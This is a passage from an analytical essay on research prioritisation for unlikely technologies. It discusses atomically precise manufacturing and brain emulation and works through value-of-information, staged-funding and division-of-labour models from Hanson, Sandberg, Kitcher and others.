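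That sentence answers the common argument from neglectedness, that a serious problem with few researchers needs more of them. How many people should have been working on a problem in 2015 depends on what they could have achieved then. The report also warns that nobody could know how much attention APM would get as it matured. If thousands of people would eventually take up the subject, someone who starts early mostly brings forward work that others would have done.

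The report describes four options for a philanthropist. The first is to hold meetings and commission studies to establish whether APM is feasible. The second is to pay for policy research, although this might achieve little until scientists agree about feasibility. The third is to fund the technology itself, which would cost more. Jones estimated that about $150 million over ten years would make the field grow significantly. The fourth and cheapest is to monitor progress and do more as dangerous capabilities come closer. Marblestone suggested reassessing the science, risks and benefits from time to time. Open Philanthropy returned to the subject at least once, in September 2016, when it spoke with Marblestone and Drexler about a workshop on molecular 3D printing and the cost of building such a printer.

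### Whether an empty field is a barren one

The Royal Society treated the lack of mainstream interest as a reason to doubt APM. The strength of that reason depends on why scientists stayed away, and Drexler and Jones gave Open Philanthropy different explanations. Drexler blamed a lack of agreement about whether APM was feasible and how to develop it. In Beckstead's notes on *A conversation with Eric Drexler on October 8th, 2014*, Drexler also refers to widespread misconceptions about the technology. Jones thought scientists stayed away because the science was very hard. He also thought there was more relevant research than there appeared to be, because experiments that nanoscientists did for other purposes bore directly on Drexler's proposals.

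Suppose a funder thinks there is a 30% chance that a field would reward study, and that 90% of fields that wouldn't reward it have no researchers. If researchers spot promising fields well enough that only 20% of those stay empty, finding the field empty should lower the funder's estimate to about 9%. If they overlook promising fields so often that 80% stay empty, the estimate should barely fall, to about 28%. An empty field is therefore strong evidence that it isn't worth studying only if competent people have looked at it and left.

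Many scientists seem never to have looked into APM. Snodin has the impression that most researchers in relevant fields haven't heard of it. He adds that the early steps have few commercial uses, which would keep companies away even if the later steps were very profitable. The National Academy committee thought Drexler's questions fell outside both conventional science, which seeks new knowledge, and conventional engineering, which designs things that people can build almost immediately. A young scientist could have avoided such questions for the sake of her career without forming any opinion about the answers.

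But there is also evidence for Jones's view. Researchers at IBM used a microscope to arrange single atoms in 1989, and Snodin wrote in 2022 that the technique didn't seem to have improved much since. He guessed that the world had come perhaps 10% of the way to APM in 35 years. Plenty of competent people worked on microscopes and proteins during those years, so the slow progress is better explained by the difficulty of the work than by the small number of people who called their work APM.

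Both men may be right. Misconceptions could keep people from pursuing APM directly, while real difficulty slowed those working on its parts. Neither explanation shows that studying the consequences of APM would be pointless. If the science is hard, APM will arrive later, so preparation is less urgent. If Drexler is right, funders face a problem, because a credible finding that APM is feasible would remove the misconceptions he thinks are holding it back.

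### Umbrello and Baum's case for early attention

In *Evaluating Future Nanotechnology* (2018), Steven Umbrello and Seth Baum respond to the objection that APM is too speculative to deserve attention. They first argue that it isn't so speculative, because ribosomes exist, microscopes can move single atoms, and three researchers won the 2016 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for making molecules whose movements they could control. They then borrow two of Roache's arguments, that a technology is easier to govern while it is immature and that unlikely outcomes deserve attention if the stakes are high enough.

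They conclude only that people shouldn't dismiss APM, and their evidence supports that. It is weaker evidence that a working factory is possible, because ribosomes and microscopes show that the basic operation can be done but not that anyone can make it fast and cheap. They also qualify the argument about governability, saying that early information is especially valuable "to the extent that" people can get it and accepting that early analysis is more ambiguous. Someone therefore has to try such an analysis to find out how much it yields.

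Umbrello and Baum try to estimate the net value of APM by adding up its effects on wealth, the environment, military affairs, surveillance, artificial intelligence, space travel and everything else, without putting numbers on them. They expect modest benefits from greater wealth, since most people would already be richer by the time APM arrived, and large benefits for the environment. In military affairs, cheap precision weapons might persuade states to give up nuclear arms, but rogue groups might build arsenals of their own. They think the effect on AI would be harmful, because faster computers could leave people less time to correct a rapidly improving system. Their tentative total is positive, but they say no definitive conclusion is possible.

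The environmental benefit, perhaps the largest part of the estimated total, came partly from cheap solar panels. At the time of the analysis, solar power still couldn't compete with fossil fuels in most of the world. Ordinary manufacturers have since cut prices so far that solar is often the cheapest source of new electricity, so APM now has less to add there. This is a mild case of nearsightedness, in which a sensible analysis went partly out of date within a few years because a different industry changed.

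*A Comprehensive Analysis of the Future of Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (Shvydun, Bristot and Sato, 2024) argues that speculative writing about APM, including Umbrello and Baum's, has had minimal impact on its development, because development went in a completely different direction. While writers discussed self-copying robots and limitless wealth, researchers were folding DNA into boxes and gears that might carry drugs, and making circuits on silicon surfaces atom by atom. The paper doesn't measure the literature's influence, and work on risks can be useful without guiding engineers. But its claim is a good argument against planning in detail for one imagined machine, though not against monitoring the field, since anyone doing that would notice the change of direction.

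### Snodin's estimates

Snodin's 4–5% chance that advanced nanotechnology arrives by 2040 is the sum of two estimates. He gives a 1–2% chance that it arrives without transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. The other 3% or so is the chance that it arrives after transformative AI has sped up the rest of technology. He gets this figure by multiplying a 16% chance of transformative AI by 2040, a 50% chance that advanced nanotechnology is feasible, and a 40% chance that someone then develops it before 2040.

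The total depends heavily on the chance of transformative AI by 2040. Raising that chance from 16% to 50% brings the figure for the AI route to 10%. But Snodin thinks nanotechnology strategy work will probably be much less useful if transformative AI comes first, because it is hard to plan for the world after that. 80,000 Hours' *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* raises the same doubt about work done now if automated research later produces the technology. A higher chance of arrival through AI therefore does little to strengthen the case for preparing today, and may weaken it by making the other route less likely. For someone deciding whether to hire a researcher, the relevant figure is closer to 1–2%.

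Even with a chance that small, Snodin recommended expanding the field from half a post or less to two or three people working at least half time, and perhaps to the equivalent of four full-time posts within five years. He recommended this even though he ranked the field a bit below AI safety, AI governance and biological risk for a researcher equally suited to each. 80,000 Hours wants at least two or three people working full time, though it rates the problem only "sometimes recommended". By comparison, Snodin guessed that $10–100 million a year was going into work reasonably well directed towards building the technology.

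Snodin also proposes specific work for the new researchers. They could imagine learning that advanced nanotechnology will arrive in 2032 and ask what they would do. The answers might reveal something worth doing now, and would otherwise serve as a contingency plan. The researchers could also work out which technical abilities would have the most important effects, forecast when engineers will reach them, and identify the research groups and bottlenecks worth watching. These tasks would be useful even if APM turned out very different from Drexler's design.

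### Warning time and serial work

Snodin expects the technology's development to be long and visible, with companies and universities working openly, much as in AI, which is a reason to wait. But he thinks some of the preparation may be serial work, whose steps must be done in order. Developing the concepts for a new subject takes time, as does teaching them to newcomers. He is very uncertain how much of the work is like this, but guesses that at least some is.

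Suppose preparation begins with five years of serial groundwork, followed by 40 person-years of policy work that 20 people could complete in two years. Preparation then takes at least seven years, however much money is available. If warning comes ten years before the technology arrives, all of this work can wait for the warning, but if it comes only four years before, three years of the groundwork must already be finished. One or two people can do that groundwork, and hiring 20 now would not speed it up. Snodin similarly recommends a little foundational work now, careful monitoring, and readiness to spend much more if progress accelerates.

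Snodin expects a long warning. But if the technology arrives within 20 years, progress will probably have been surprisingly fast, so there will have been less warning than usual. A funder who values early work mainly in case the technology arrives early therefore can't assume the usual warning time. Snodin thinks the most likely cause of such a surprise, apart from AI, is quick progress with scanning probe microscopes, which sense a surface with a very fine tip and can also move atoms on it.

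Warning time also depends on somebody watching. Open Philanthropy's interviewees were confident that an observer would get warning if they followed the field closely and knew what to look for. With half a full-time position or less in the field, it is not obvious who that observer is. Unlike ignoring the field, waiting for a warning therefore costs money, even if only part of one person's salary.

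### How studying the technology could do harm

So far the worst outcome of studying APM too early has been wasted effort, but Snodin also worries about doing damage. He thinks speeding up advanced nanotechnology would probably be bad, because its effects could be very good or very bad, faster progress might attract more people and so be hard to reverse, and waiting gives us time to learn more. Public discussion that makes the technology sound exciting could speed it up, and so few people pay attention to it now that a small group could noticeably increase that attention. Talk of military uses worries him most, because it might steer developers towards them.

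Careful research, like hype, could speed up the development of APM. Forecasting when APM will arrive requires mapping the technical routes to it, and that map would help anyone who wanted to build it. If researchers kept their results private, other experts couldn't correct them, and the people best placed to comment often want the technology to come sooner. Snodin suggests that funders could ask researchers to get approval from particular people before sharing work outside a trusted circle.

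Some of the other dangers come from doing the work badly, which is a reason to value good judgement over a quick start. The first researchers might establish poor concepts that later researchers have to undo. They might approach officials clumsily and make them unwilling to listen to anyone else on the subject. They might also recommend a policy that seems sensible after a brief investigation but turns out to be harmful and hard to reverse.

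Snodin doesn't estimate the size of these harms but still concludes that a few people should do the work. His worry seems to apply most to public campaigns and detailed technical routes. It applies least to monitoring, since a person who reads published papers and reports privately to a funder hardly makes the technology more exciting. Companies were also already spending millions on building it by 2022, so strategists were unlikely to alert them to its potential value.

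### What a cheap look is worth

The value of information is the expected gain from learning something before choosing, rather than choosing now. Suppose a programme to prepare for a technology costs 20 units and yields 120 if the technology turns out to be real, which has a 5% chance. Starting the programme without learning more has an expected value of 0.05 × 120 − 20 = −14 units, so a sensible funder declines.

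Now suppose the funder can pay 1 unit to find out beforehand whether the technology is real. In 95% of cases it isn't, and the funder loses 1 unit. In the other 5%, the funder goes ahead with the programme and gains 100. The expected value of paying for the look is therefore 0.05 × 100 − 1 = +4 units, so the look is worthwhile even though funding the programme without it is a bad bet.

Real investigations make mistakes. Let *r* be the chance that the look gives the right answer, whichever answer that is. The funder then starts the programme in a fraction *r* of the good cases, and mistakenly in a fraction 1 − *r* of the bad ones:

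value = 0.05 × *r* × 100 − 0.95 × (1 − *r*) × 20 − 1 = 24*r* − 20

| Reliability of the look | Chance the technology is real after a favourable answer | Value of paying for the look |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | +4.0 |
| 95% | 50% | +2.8 |
| 90% | 32% | +1.6 |
| 83% | 21% | 0 |
| 80% | 17% | −0.8 |
| 75% | 14% | −1.0 |

The first look is worth its cost only if its reliability is above about 83%. Below about 79%, even a favourable answer leaves the chance too low to justify the programme, so the funder would do nothing either way. The formula no longer applies there, and the loss stays at the 1 unit spent on the look.

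False alarms do more damage than missed opportunities in this example because unworkable technologies are much more common than workable ones. An examiner who rejects every unworkable technology but also half of the workable ones is worth +1.5, while one who approves every workable technology and half of the unworkable ones is worth −1, because that approval is too unreliable to act on. A funder paying for a first look at an unlikely technology should therefore include examiners who are hard to convince.

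A look is also worth less when the starting chance is lower. At 2% instead of 5%, a perfect look has a net value of +1, and at 1% it only breaks even. The price of a look matters too. For the 5% technology, a perfect look is worth buying at any price below 5 units, but one that is 90% reliable is worth buying only below 2.6.

Open Philanthropy's investigation would do badly in the table if judged as a test of feasibility, because its five conversations didn't resolve the scientists' disagreement. Beckstead didn't try to resolve it, and thought that weighing the technical arguments would take substantial additional work. The investigation was better at answering the easier question of whether a funder needed to act in 2015 or could watch and wait. To answer it, Beckstead only needed to learn that there was no significant risk yet and that a close observer would probably see one coming.

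### Staged funding in economics

Kevin Roberts and Martin Weitzman worked out the general theory of such decisions in *Funding Criteria for Research, Development, and Exploration Projects* (1981). They consider a project in which the funder pays for one stage at a time, learns more about the final benefit as the project goes on, and may stop at any point. Their example of a cheap look is a seismic test before drilling for oil. Drilling the well may lose money on average, but paying for the test can still be right if the company will drill only after a good result.

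For projects that pay nothing until every stage is complete, they derive an exact rule. Let *C* be the expected cost of finishing, μ the expected benefit, and σ the standard deviation of the benefit, which measures how uncertain it is. The funder should continue if

*C* ≤ E[*Y* | *Y* ≥ μ]

where *Y* is a random quantity with a normal distribution, a mean of zero and the same standard deviation σ. The right-hand side is the average of *Y* over those values that are at least μ. It rises with μ, so for any cost and uncertainty there is a lowest expected benefit at which the funder should carry on.

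If finishing a project costs 20 and its benefit is certain, the benefit must be at least 20 to justify continuing. If the benefit is uncertain, the minimum expected benefit falls to about 16 with a standard deviation of 10, roughly zero with 25, and about −36 with 50. So a funder can be right to continue with a project that would do harm on average if it were always completed. The funder can stop before the end, and greater uncertainty means a greater chance of learning that the project is far better than it seemed.

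This reverses one premise of the argument for ignoring a field. An uncertain arrival date lowers the expected benefit of preparing, but uncertainty that research can remove raises the value of a first stage. However, the rule relies on assumptions that fit APM poorly. Roberts and Weitzman assume that uncertainty shrinks in proportion to the remaining cost, so that spending steadily reduces it, but forty interviews might leave a funder no wiser about APM than five did. They also assume that the benefit is normally distributed, whereas preparing for APM would most likely achieve nothing and might occasionally achieve a great deal. The argument about the seismic test relies on neither assumption, but it does require that the test not affect the oil, and a credible report that APM is feasible might bring APM closer.

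Weitzman's earlier paper, *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (1979), covers a funder with several rival options. The funder can pay to learn each option's reward but will finally choose only one. Weitzman gives each option a reservation price, which is the sure reward that would leave the funder indifferent between taking it and paying to inspect the option. The funder should first inspect the option with the highest reservation price.

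The long shot in the example has a 5% chance of gaining 100, and a safer field might have a 50% chance of gaining 30, each with an inspection fee of 1. The safer field is worth three times as much on average, 15 against 5. But the long shot's reservation price is 80 and the safer field's is 28, so the funder should look at the long shot first. A field can therefore rank low for a full programme but high for a first look. The order changes the expected total by only 0.05 in this case, but leaving out the long shot lowers it by about 3.3.

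### APM in 2026

Much of the money for building APM has come from the Canadian Bank Note Company. The Government of Canada's *Minister Bains announces investment that will position Canada as global leader* (2019) records that the government put C$40 million into the company's sister firm, CBN Nano Technologies, in July 2019. BetaKit, a Canadian technology news site, reported that the project would cost C$220 million in total, with the Canadian Bank Note Company paying the other C$180 million.

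The company's scientists began by removing atoms. *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (Somewhereville, 2026), a celebratory post on one scientist's blog, describes how they repeatedly pulled hydrogen off a silicon surface with a specially designed molecule. In May 2026 they reported that they could also add atoms. *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (Cowie, Deimert and colleagues, 2026) describes how they attached carbon to chosen points on silicon and then built on it.

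The scientists work at 4 degrees above absolute zero. Tall molecules, each carrying a pair of carbon atoms, stand on a silicon surface, and a hydrogen-coated silicon chip hangs above them. The scientists use voltage pulses to knock two hydrogen atoms off the chip, which leaves a reactive spot. They strip a protective iodine atom from one of the molecules, switch off the voltage, and bring the two surfaces together in steps of 50 trillionths of a metre. When they pull the surfaces apart, the carbon pair stays on the chip. They repeated the process on the same spot to extend a pair into a chain of four carbon atoms, a structure nobody had reported before.

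Single placements succeeded in 184 of 197 attempts, or 93%. The team also built a pattern of eight carbon atoms in four steps, with success rates of 93%, 97%, 92% and 84%, which gives about a 70% chance of completing the pattern without an error. At 93% a step, the chance of completing 100 steps without an error is less than one in a thousand, so a larger object would need much better reliability or a way to repair mistakes. A kilogram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²⁵ atoms. To place them in pairs within Drexler's three hours, a factory would need more than a million billion devices, each performing a million operations a second.

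Automation has also improved, though on an easier task. AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026) reports that researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory have trained an AI system to manipulate individual molecules. According to Techno-Science's *Esta IA constrói um material, molécula por molécula*, the system pushed 37 carbon monoxide molecules across a copper surface into a honeycomb, using about 900 moves over more than 25 hours. The electrons in the honeycomb behaved as they do in graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick. A person still had to repair the microscope's tip at times, and the method is far from an industrial process.

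People who want to build the factory have become more specific about how. The Nanofactory Collaboration, a group that aimed to design and build one out of diamond-like material, says that the first comprehensive description of a possible route appeared in 2025. Hackaday's *Mechanosynthesis Of Atomic Carbon Structures Using Inverted-Mode STM* (2026) describes the Canadian result as another step toward advanced nanotechnology, but not yet a molecular assembler.

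The Canadian results make Snodin's 2022 remark about atomic manipulation out of date, and they come from the kind of microscope he thought most likely to produce a surprise. 80,000 Hours lists the founding of commercial research companies as one example of a warning sign, but by that standard the first warning came before 2020, when the project could barely have begun. Reliability per step is now good enough to measure, though speed is still many orders of magnitude below Drexler's figure and the carbon work still needs extreme cold. An observer would learn more by tracking how many bonds a machine can make in an hour, how many tips can work at once and how warm the equipment can be than by counting companies. If one of those figures began to double every year or two, a second look would be worth far more than the first one was in 2015.

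## Brain emulation: how much study a one-percent scenario deserves

Someone who studies the future in general has to divide attention among dozens of possible technologies, unlike a funder considering a first look at atomically precise manufacturing alone. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, proposed a way to do this while defending his unusual choice to study brain emulation.

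To emulate a brain, engineers would scan a particular person's brain in fine detail and run it as software. Hanson calls the result an "em". In an interview with John Horgan, *When Simulations Replace Reality*, he said this would require cheap computers, scans with enough spatial and chemical resolution, and a model of how each kind of brain cell processes signals. Engineers wouldn't have to understand how the cells produce thought, just as a programmer can run an old program on a new machine by imitating the old machine, without knowing how the program works. Hanson thought all three would probably be good enough within about a century.

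His book *The Age of Em* (2016) assumes that this has happened and works out the consequences for society. In a passage Bryan Caplan quotes in his Econlib review, Hanson expects wages to fall almost to the cost of the hardware that ems run on, because anyone could copy a skilled em. Hanson told Horgan that many people had discussed whether ems were possible or conscious, but that he was the first, and mostly the only, person to analyse their social consequences carefully.

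He defended the book by arguing that if the future is important enough for a hundred books exploring scenarios, then each scenario with at least a 1% chance is worth a book, and that ems meet that standard. The probabilities of mutually exclusive scenarios cannot add up to more than 100%, so at most a hundred of them can reach 1%, and a hundred books would cover them all. That doesn't make his rule the best use of a hundred books, because a fiftieth book on the most likely future might do more good than the first on an unlikely one.

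Hanson puts the chance of the exact scenario in his book at much less than one in a thousand. He expects the analysis to usefully inform at least 30% of future situations if his key assumptions hold, and at least 10% whether or not they hold. These two figures are higher than 1%, but they measure how widely the analysis applies, not how likely the scenario is. Anders Sandberg, who wrote a 2008 roadmap to brain emulation with Nick Bostrom, quotes Hanson's estimates in a review that follows his blog post *How much should we spread out across future scenarios?*. If 30% and 10% are exact figures and the book is useless when its assumptions fail, the chance that the assumptions hold is about one in three.

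One assumption is that ems will be the first machines to match humans at every kind of task. Ordinary AI has advanced much faster than brain emulation since 2016, so a one-in-three chance is now far too high. Sandberg also thought that Hanson had done too little to show that emulation was plausible. This made the book look a bit like the "if and then" reasoning that Nordmann criticised, although Hanson does give a probability for the "if".

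### Emulation research in 2025 and 2026

Fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, according to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025). By then, researchers had complete wiring maps of worm and fruit fly brains, but the largest densely mapped piece of mouse brain was a cubic millimetre, about 0.2% of the whole. Nobody had recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems connected a model of a fruit fly's brain to a simulated body. A few of the model's neurons controlled the body's turning, speed and feeding, according to Digitaltoo's *La mosca virtual con cerebro real* (2026). The brain model dated from 2024, and The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported that Eon had not released the new part, the link to the body.

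Later in the year, hobbyists used a newly released map of a male fly's nervous system to make virtual flies play video games. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026) explained that "we have not uploaded flies" and that most of the demonstrations lacked a full loop from sensing to movement. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* predicts the first human emulation in the next few decades rather than the next few years.

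### How returns determine the shares

Suppose that exactly one of several scenarios will happen, and that only the work on that scenario pays off. Scenario *i* has probability *p*ᵢ and gets *x*ᵢ of the *N* available researchers, whose work is worth *f*(*x*ᵢ) if the scenario happens. The best plan maximizes the sum of *p*ᵢ*f*(*x*ᵢ). Under that plan, as under Peirce's rule, the marginal value, *p*ᵢ times the slope of *f*, is the same for every scenario that gets any researchers.

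With logarithmic returns, each doubling of effort adds the same benefit. The slope of ln *x* is 1/*x*, so *p*ᵢ/*x*ᵢ must be equal across scenarios, which gives

*x*ᵢ = *p*ᵢ*N*

If returns to research are logarithmic and the scenarios matter equally, a 1% scenario should get 1% of the researchers. Hanson's rule is therefore right in this case, as long as likelier scenarios get proportionally more books. If the stakes differ, effort should be proportional to probability times stakes, so a 1% scenario that matters ten times as much as the 99% alternative should get about 9% of the effort.

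If value instead grows as effort to the power *a*, with *a* between 0 and 1, the same reasoning gives shares proportional to

*p*^(1/(1 − *a*))

When *a* is 0.5, value grows as the square root of effort, and each scenario's share of effort is proportional to the square of its probability. A 1% scenario then gets 1/2500 of the effort that a 50% scenario gets, not 1/50. As *a* approaches 1, the exponent on probability grows without limit, and with linear returns all the effort goes to the most likely scenario.

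The table applies this to 100 researchers and two scenarios, at 1% and 99%.

| How value grows with effort | Shares follow | Researchers on the 1% scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Linearly | The likeliest scenario takes all | 0 |
| As the square root | *p*² | 0.01 |
| As the logarithm | *p* | 1 |
| Each doubling halves what remains unsolved | √*p* | 9 |

Hanson wanted a result like the last row. *Why Does Research Clump?*, a blog post by an ancient historian, quotes him at length. He estimated that ordinary human-level AI got at least a hundred times as much attention as ems, and very much doubted that it was a hundred times as likely to come first. Even if ems had only 1% of the chance of ordinary AI, he wrote, they would deserve "much more than 1%" of the thinkers. Logarithmic returns give ems only about 1%, so a larger share requires returns that diminish faster than the logarithm.

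His complaint about the hundredfold gap also depends on the returns to research. If ordinary AI was ten times as likely as ems to come first, a proportional split would have given it ten times the attention, and by that standard ems were neglected. But if returns grow with the square root of effort, the right ratio is a hundred to one, which matches the gap he observed.

Hanson relied mainly on his own experience for evidence. He saw sharply diminishing returns as he worked on the book, and little sign that a topic needs a critical mass of people. But an author who tires of a subject after several years can judge what another month of his own work would add, not what a second author would find. The historian argues that people are bad at seeing the weaknesses in their own ideas, so a lone researcher's conclusions are unreliable until others have argued with them. If so, the second and third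 people to study ems might each add more than the first did.

### When a field should get nobody

If returns are purely logarithmic, leaving a field empty is never justified. The marginal value *p*/*x* grows without limit as *x* shrinks to zero, so the first small amount of effort is worth more than anything else a researcher could do, however unlikely the scenario. This result comes from the shape of the curve, and nobody has observed it in a real field. Square-root returns have the same defect, though the amount of effort they imply is tiny. The 0.01 of a researcher in the table is two or three working days a year.

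To answer the field question we need a curve on which the first unit of effort has a limited value. A simple one is

*f*(*x*) = ln(1 + *x*/*k*)

The marginal value is now *p*/(*k* + *x*). It starts at *p*/*k* and has fallen by half when effort reaches *k*. A small *k* means that the first few people take most of the easy gains, and a large *k* means that a field stays productive as it fills up. At the best division of effort between two scenarios with the same *k*, the less likely one gets

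*x* = *p*(*N* + 2*k*) − *k*

or nothing if this is negative.

With 100 researchers, a 1% scenario and a *k* of 0.5, the formula gives 0.51, or about half a researcher. If researchers can't split their time, assigning one to the scenario is still slightly better than assigning none. With a *k* of 5, the formula gives −3.9, so nobody should study it. The first unit of effort on the unlikely scenario then adds only 0.01/5 = 0.002, while the hundredth researcher on the likely scenario adds about 0.0094, more than four times as much. At the same 1% probability, whether anyone should study the unlikely scenario depends on how quickly researchers on the likely one run out of useful work.

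A field should therefore get no researchers when its first unit of effort, worth probability times stakes divided by *k*, would add more value elsewhere. The first unit is the most valuable on this curve, so if it isn't justified, no later unit is. The answer can change as the research community grows. With a *k* of 5, the 1% scenario deserves its first effort once there are more than 490 researchers in total. The formula treats that total as fixed and leaves out effort that others will add later.

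Another reason Hanson gives for never leaving a large problem entirely alone is that some people always have to ask whether it is time to start, and they can't judge that without thinking about the problem. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, recorded in 2019, he argued that it was too early to put much effort into the risks of AI, but that the right amount is "not zero at any time". He suggested that a dozen people could be enough.

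This argument doesn't depend on the shape of a returns curve, but it doesn't show that every field needs its own researcher. Hanson says that the people who keep watch can work in related areas, as long as they are skilled enough to notice when the time has come. One person could therefore watch several technologies.

### Sandberg's simulation

Sandberg shared Hanson's intuition that people should spread their effort across scenarios more evenly than in proportion to their probabilities, and he wrote a simulation to see when this holds. He gave a set of scenarios random probabilities and let a planner divide one unit of effort among them in proportion to each probability raised to a power α. At α = 0 every scenario gets the same share, at α = 1 the shares are proportional to the probabilities, and above 1 the planner favours the likely scenarios more than proportionally. One scenario then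 came about, and the planner scored the square root of the effort spent on it.

When the planner knew the true probabilities, spreading effort evenly did badly. With two scenarios, an even split scored about 0.71, while favouring the more likely one raised the average to about 0.8 and beat the even split three times out of four. Sandberg remarked that this result didn't fit his or Hanson's intuitions at all, but it agrees with the formula for power returns, in which the best α is exactly 2 when value grows as the square root of effort.

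Under square-root returns, Hanson's rule of proportional shares can do slightly worse than ignoring the unlikely scenario. If the scenarios have chances of 1% and 99%, a planner who ignores the unlikely one scores 0.990 on average, while one who gives it 1% of the effort scores 0.986. The best possible plan beats ignoring it by only 0.00005.

Sandberg then dropped the assumption that the planner knows the true probabilities. When the estimated probabilities were pure noise, an even spread was best, because favouring any scenario meant betting on a random guess. With partly accurate estimates the best α lay in between, and he found that it was roughly four times the weight of truth in the estimate. This rule gives the correct value of 2 for an equal mixture of truth and noise, but it can't hold all the way to perfect knowledge, where it gives 4 and the correct value is again 2.

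He also let the planner spend some of the budget on better estimates before dividing the rest. This helped surprisingly little, because effort spent on forecasting is no longer available for the scenarios, and even perfect information improves the score only modestly. A small investment in forecasting was worthwhile when estimates were easy to improve, but when they were hard to improve, the planner did best to skip it and spread the effort evenly. His planner had to commit the whole budget, unlike a funder who pays in stages and can stop after a bad result.

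Sandberg concluded that Hanson was right after all. The number of possible futures is very large and extra forecasting soon stops improving the probabilities, so people should explore as many scenarios as they feasibly can. But an even spread wins in the simulation because people don't know which futures are likelier, whereas Hanson must tell a 1% chance from a 0.1% chance to decide that ems deserve a book and some other future doesn't. If nobody can do that, the 1% threshold has no use, and if somebody can, concentrating on the likelier futures does better in the simulation. There is some middle ground, since a person might be confident that the chance of ems is above 1% without knowing whether it is 2% or 20%.

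Studying a scenario may also take some minimum effort, as writing a book does. Sandberg noted that the planner would then have to leave some scenarios out, and he found the loss from doing so fairly mild. A few thorough studies may therefore be almost as useful as a thin survey of everything.

### Kitcher's chemists

The philosopher Philip Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, asked a similar question about rival methods for solving one problem. In his story, many chemists want to discover the structure of a very important molecule. They can use X-ray crystallography or guess at the structure by building models. Everyone agrees that crystallography gives any individual chemist the better chance, so they all use it. But only model-building would have worked, so they still haven't found the structure.

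Kitcher supposes that *n* workers on a method succeed with probability *p*(1 − *e*^(−*rn*)), where *p* is the method's chance of success with unlimited workers and *r* measures how quickly it responds to extra people. For simplicity he also assumes that the two methods cannot both succeed. That makes the problem mathematically the same as dividing effort between two rival futures. With *N* chemists, the best number for the stronger method is

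*n* = *N*/2 + (ln *p*₁ − ln *p*₂)/(2*r*)

and the weaker method should get people only if ln *p*₁ − ln *p*₂ is less than *rN*.

Suppose there are 100 chemists, and with unlimited workers X-rays would have an 80% chance of success and model-building 10%. If *r* is 0.5, the first person on a method achieves 39% of the chance it would have with unlimited workers. The best split is 52 to 48, which raises the chance of finding the structure from 80% to 90%. If *r* is 0.03, only about 15 people should build models, and if it is 0.02, nobody should. So with the same two probabilities, the weaker method can get anywhere from none of the workforce to almost half, depending on *r*. Returns that level off this fast come closer to Hanson's intuition than the logarithm does.

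The community can fail even when every chemist is reasonable. Each compares the two methods as if working alone, when the useful comparison is between adding a hundredth person to X-rays and adding a first to models. Kitcher shows that ambition can correct this. If everyone wants the prize for solving the problem, and each person on the successful method has an equal chance of winning it, a chemist gains by leaving a crowded method for an emptier one. With an *r* of 0.5, these selfish chemists settle at about 89 on X-rays and 11 on models. That is far from the ideal split, but the chance of success is still almost exactly 90%, because 11 people are enough to bring the weaker method close to its maximum chance of success.

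Hanson thinks a similar motive has the opposite effect, with people crowding into popular topics because they want the approval of a large group. Both accounts can be true, since a prize for the right answer encourages people to spread out, while the desire for colleagues' approval brings them together. Research on distant futures offers very little prospect of a prize, because nobody can award one for studying the right future until it arrives, and the researchers may have retired by then.

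Kitcher also considers methods where adding people helps little at first, then a lot once enough have joined, then little again. A lone chemist who switches to such a method when nobody else is using it achieves almost nothing, so a large community can keep using one method even when everybody wants the prize. His remedy is a laboratory director who can move a whole group at once. Research on a neglected future has the same problem if it needs five people with different skills. One volunteer's work may be wasted, so a funder should pay for the whole group or for nobody.

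In the 1920s and 1930s, calculations seemed to show that no force could move the continents, but Alexander du Toit and a few others kept developing the theory of continental drift. Kitcher thinks geology was better off because they did. That is easy to agree with now that the theory is accepted, but he says the same of Joseph Priestley, who defended the mistaken phlogiston theory of combustion long after most chemists had abandoned it. The fair test is whether checking a theory was worth a few careers, given what people knew then.

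The chemists in Kitcher's model all know how promising each method is. Michael Weisberg and Ryan Muldoon have criticised the model, and the University of Pennsylvania's *Division of Cognitive Labor* describes Weisberg's alternative, in which researchers explore an unknown landscape of approaches and learn how promising each one is only by trying it. *Diversity and the division of cognitive labor*, a review of several such models, attributes many of the benefits of dividing the work to differences among the researchers.

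### Redrawing the scenarios

Hanson put his rule slightly differently on the podcast *Rule Breaker Investing*. He said the future is important enough for a hundred books on a hundred scenarios that each have only a 1% chance. This assumes someone has already divided the future into a hundred scenarios, and the rule includes no method for doing so.

Whether a scenario passes a 1% test depends on how broadly it is defined. If ems have a 1% chance, someone could split the scenario into a hundred equally likely variants, according to the country where the first em runs and the decade when it happens. Each variant would have a 0.01% chance and fail the test, although the overall chance of ems would still be 1%. Broadening the scenario to "machines that in some way copy human minds" would make it pass easily, much as a wider definition raised Snodin's estimate for atomically precise manufacturing.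 By Hanson's own figures, his exact scenario fails, at much less than one in a thousand, while the range of similar futures he expects his book to inform passes, at 10% or more.

Under proportional shares, splitting a scenario into variants doesn't change the total it deserves, as long as researchers can divide their time. A hundred variants that each deserve a hundredth of a researcher together deserve one researcher. The other formulas don't have this property. In the earlier example with a *k* of 5, the 1% scenario got nobody because its 99% rival was a better use of everyone's time. If someone relabels the rival as 99 separate scenarios of 1% each, all hundred scenarios are equally likely and each gets one researcher. The formula treats every variant as a new subject with its own easy gains, which is wrong if the 99 variants share most of their groundwork.

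We can avoid the problem by scoring the work instead of assigning a probability to the scenario. For each possible future, we multiply its chance by how much the book would help there, then add up the results. Suppose a book would be fully useful in futures with a total chance of 0.1% and half as useful in others with a total chance of 10%. It scores 0.1% + 5% = 5.1%, however finely we divide those futures. Broadening the subject doesn't automatically raise the score. A vaguer book that is a tenth as useful in futures with a total chance of 40% scores only 4%.

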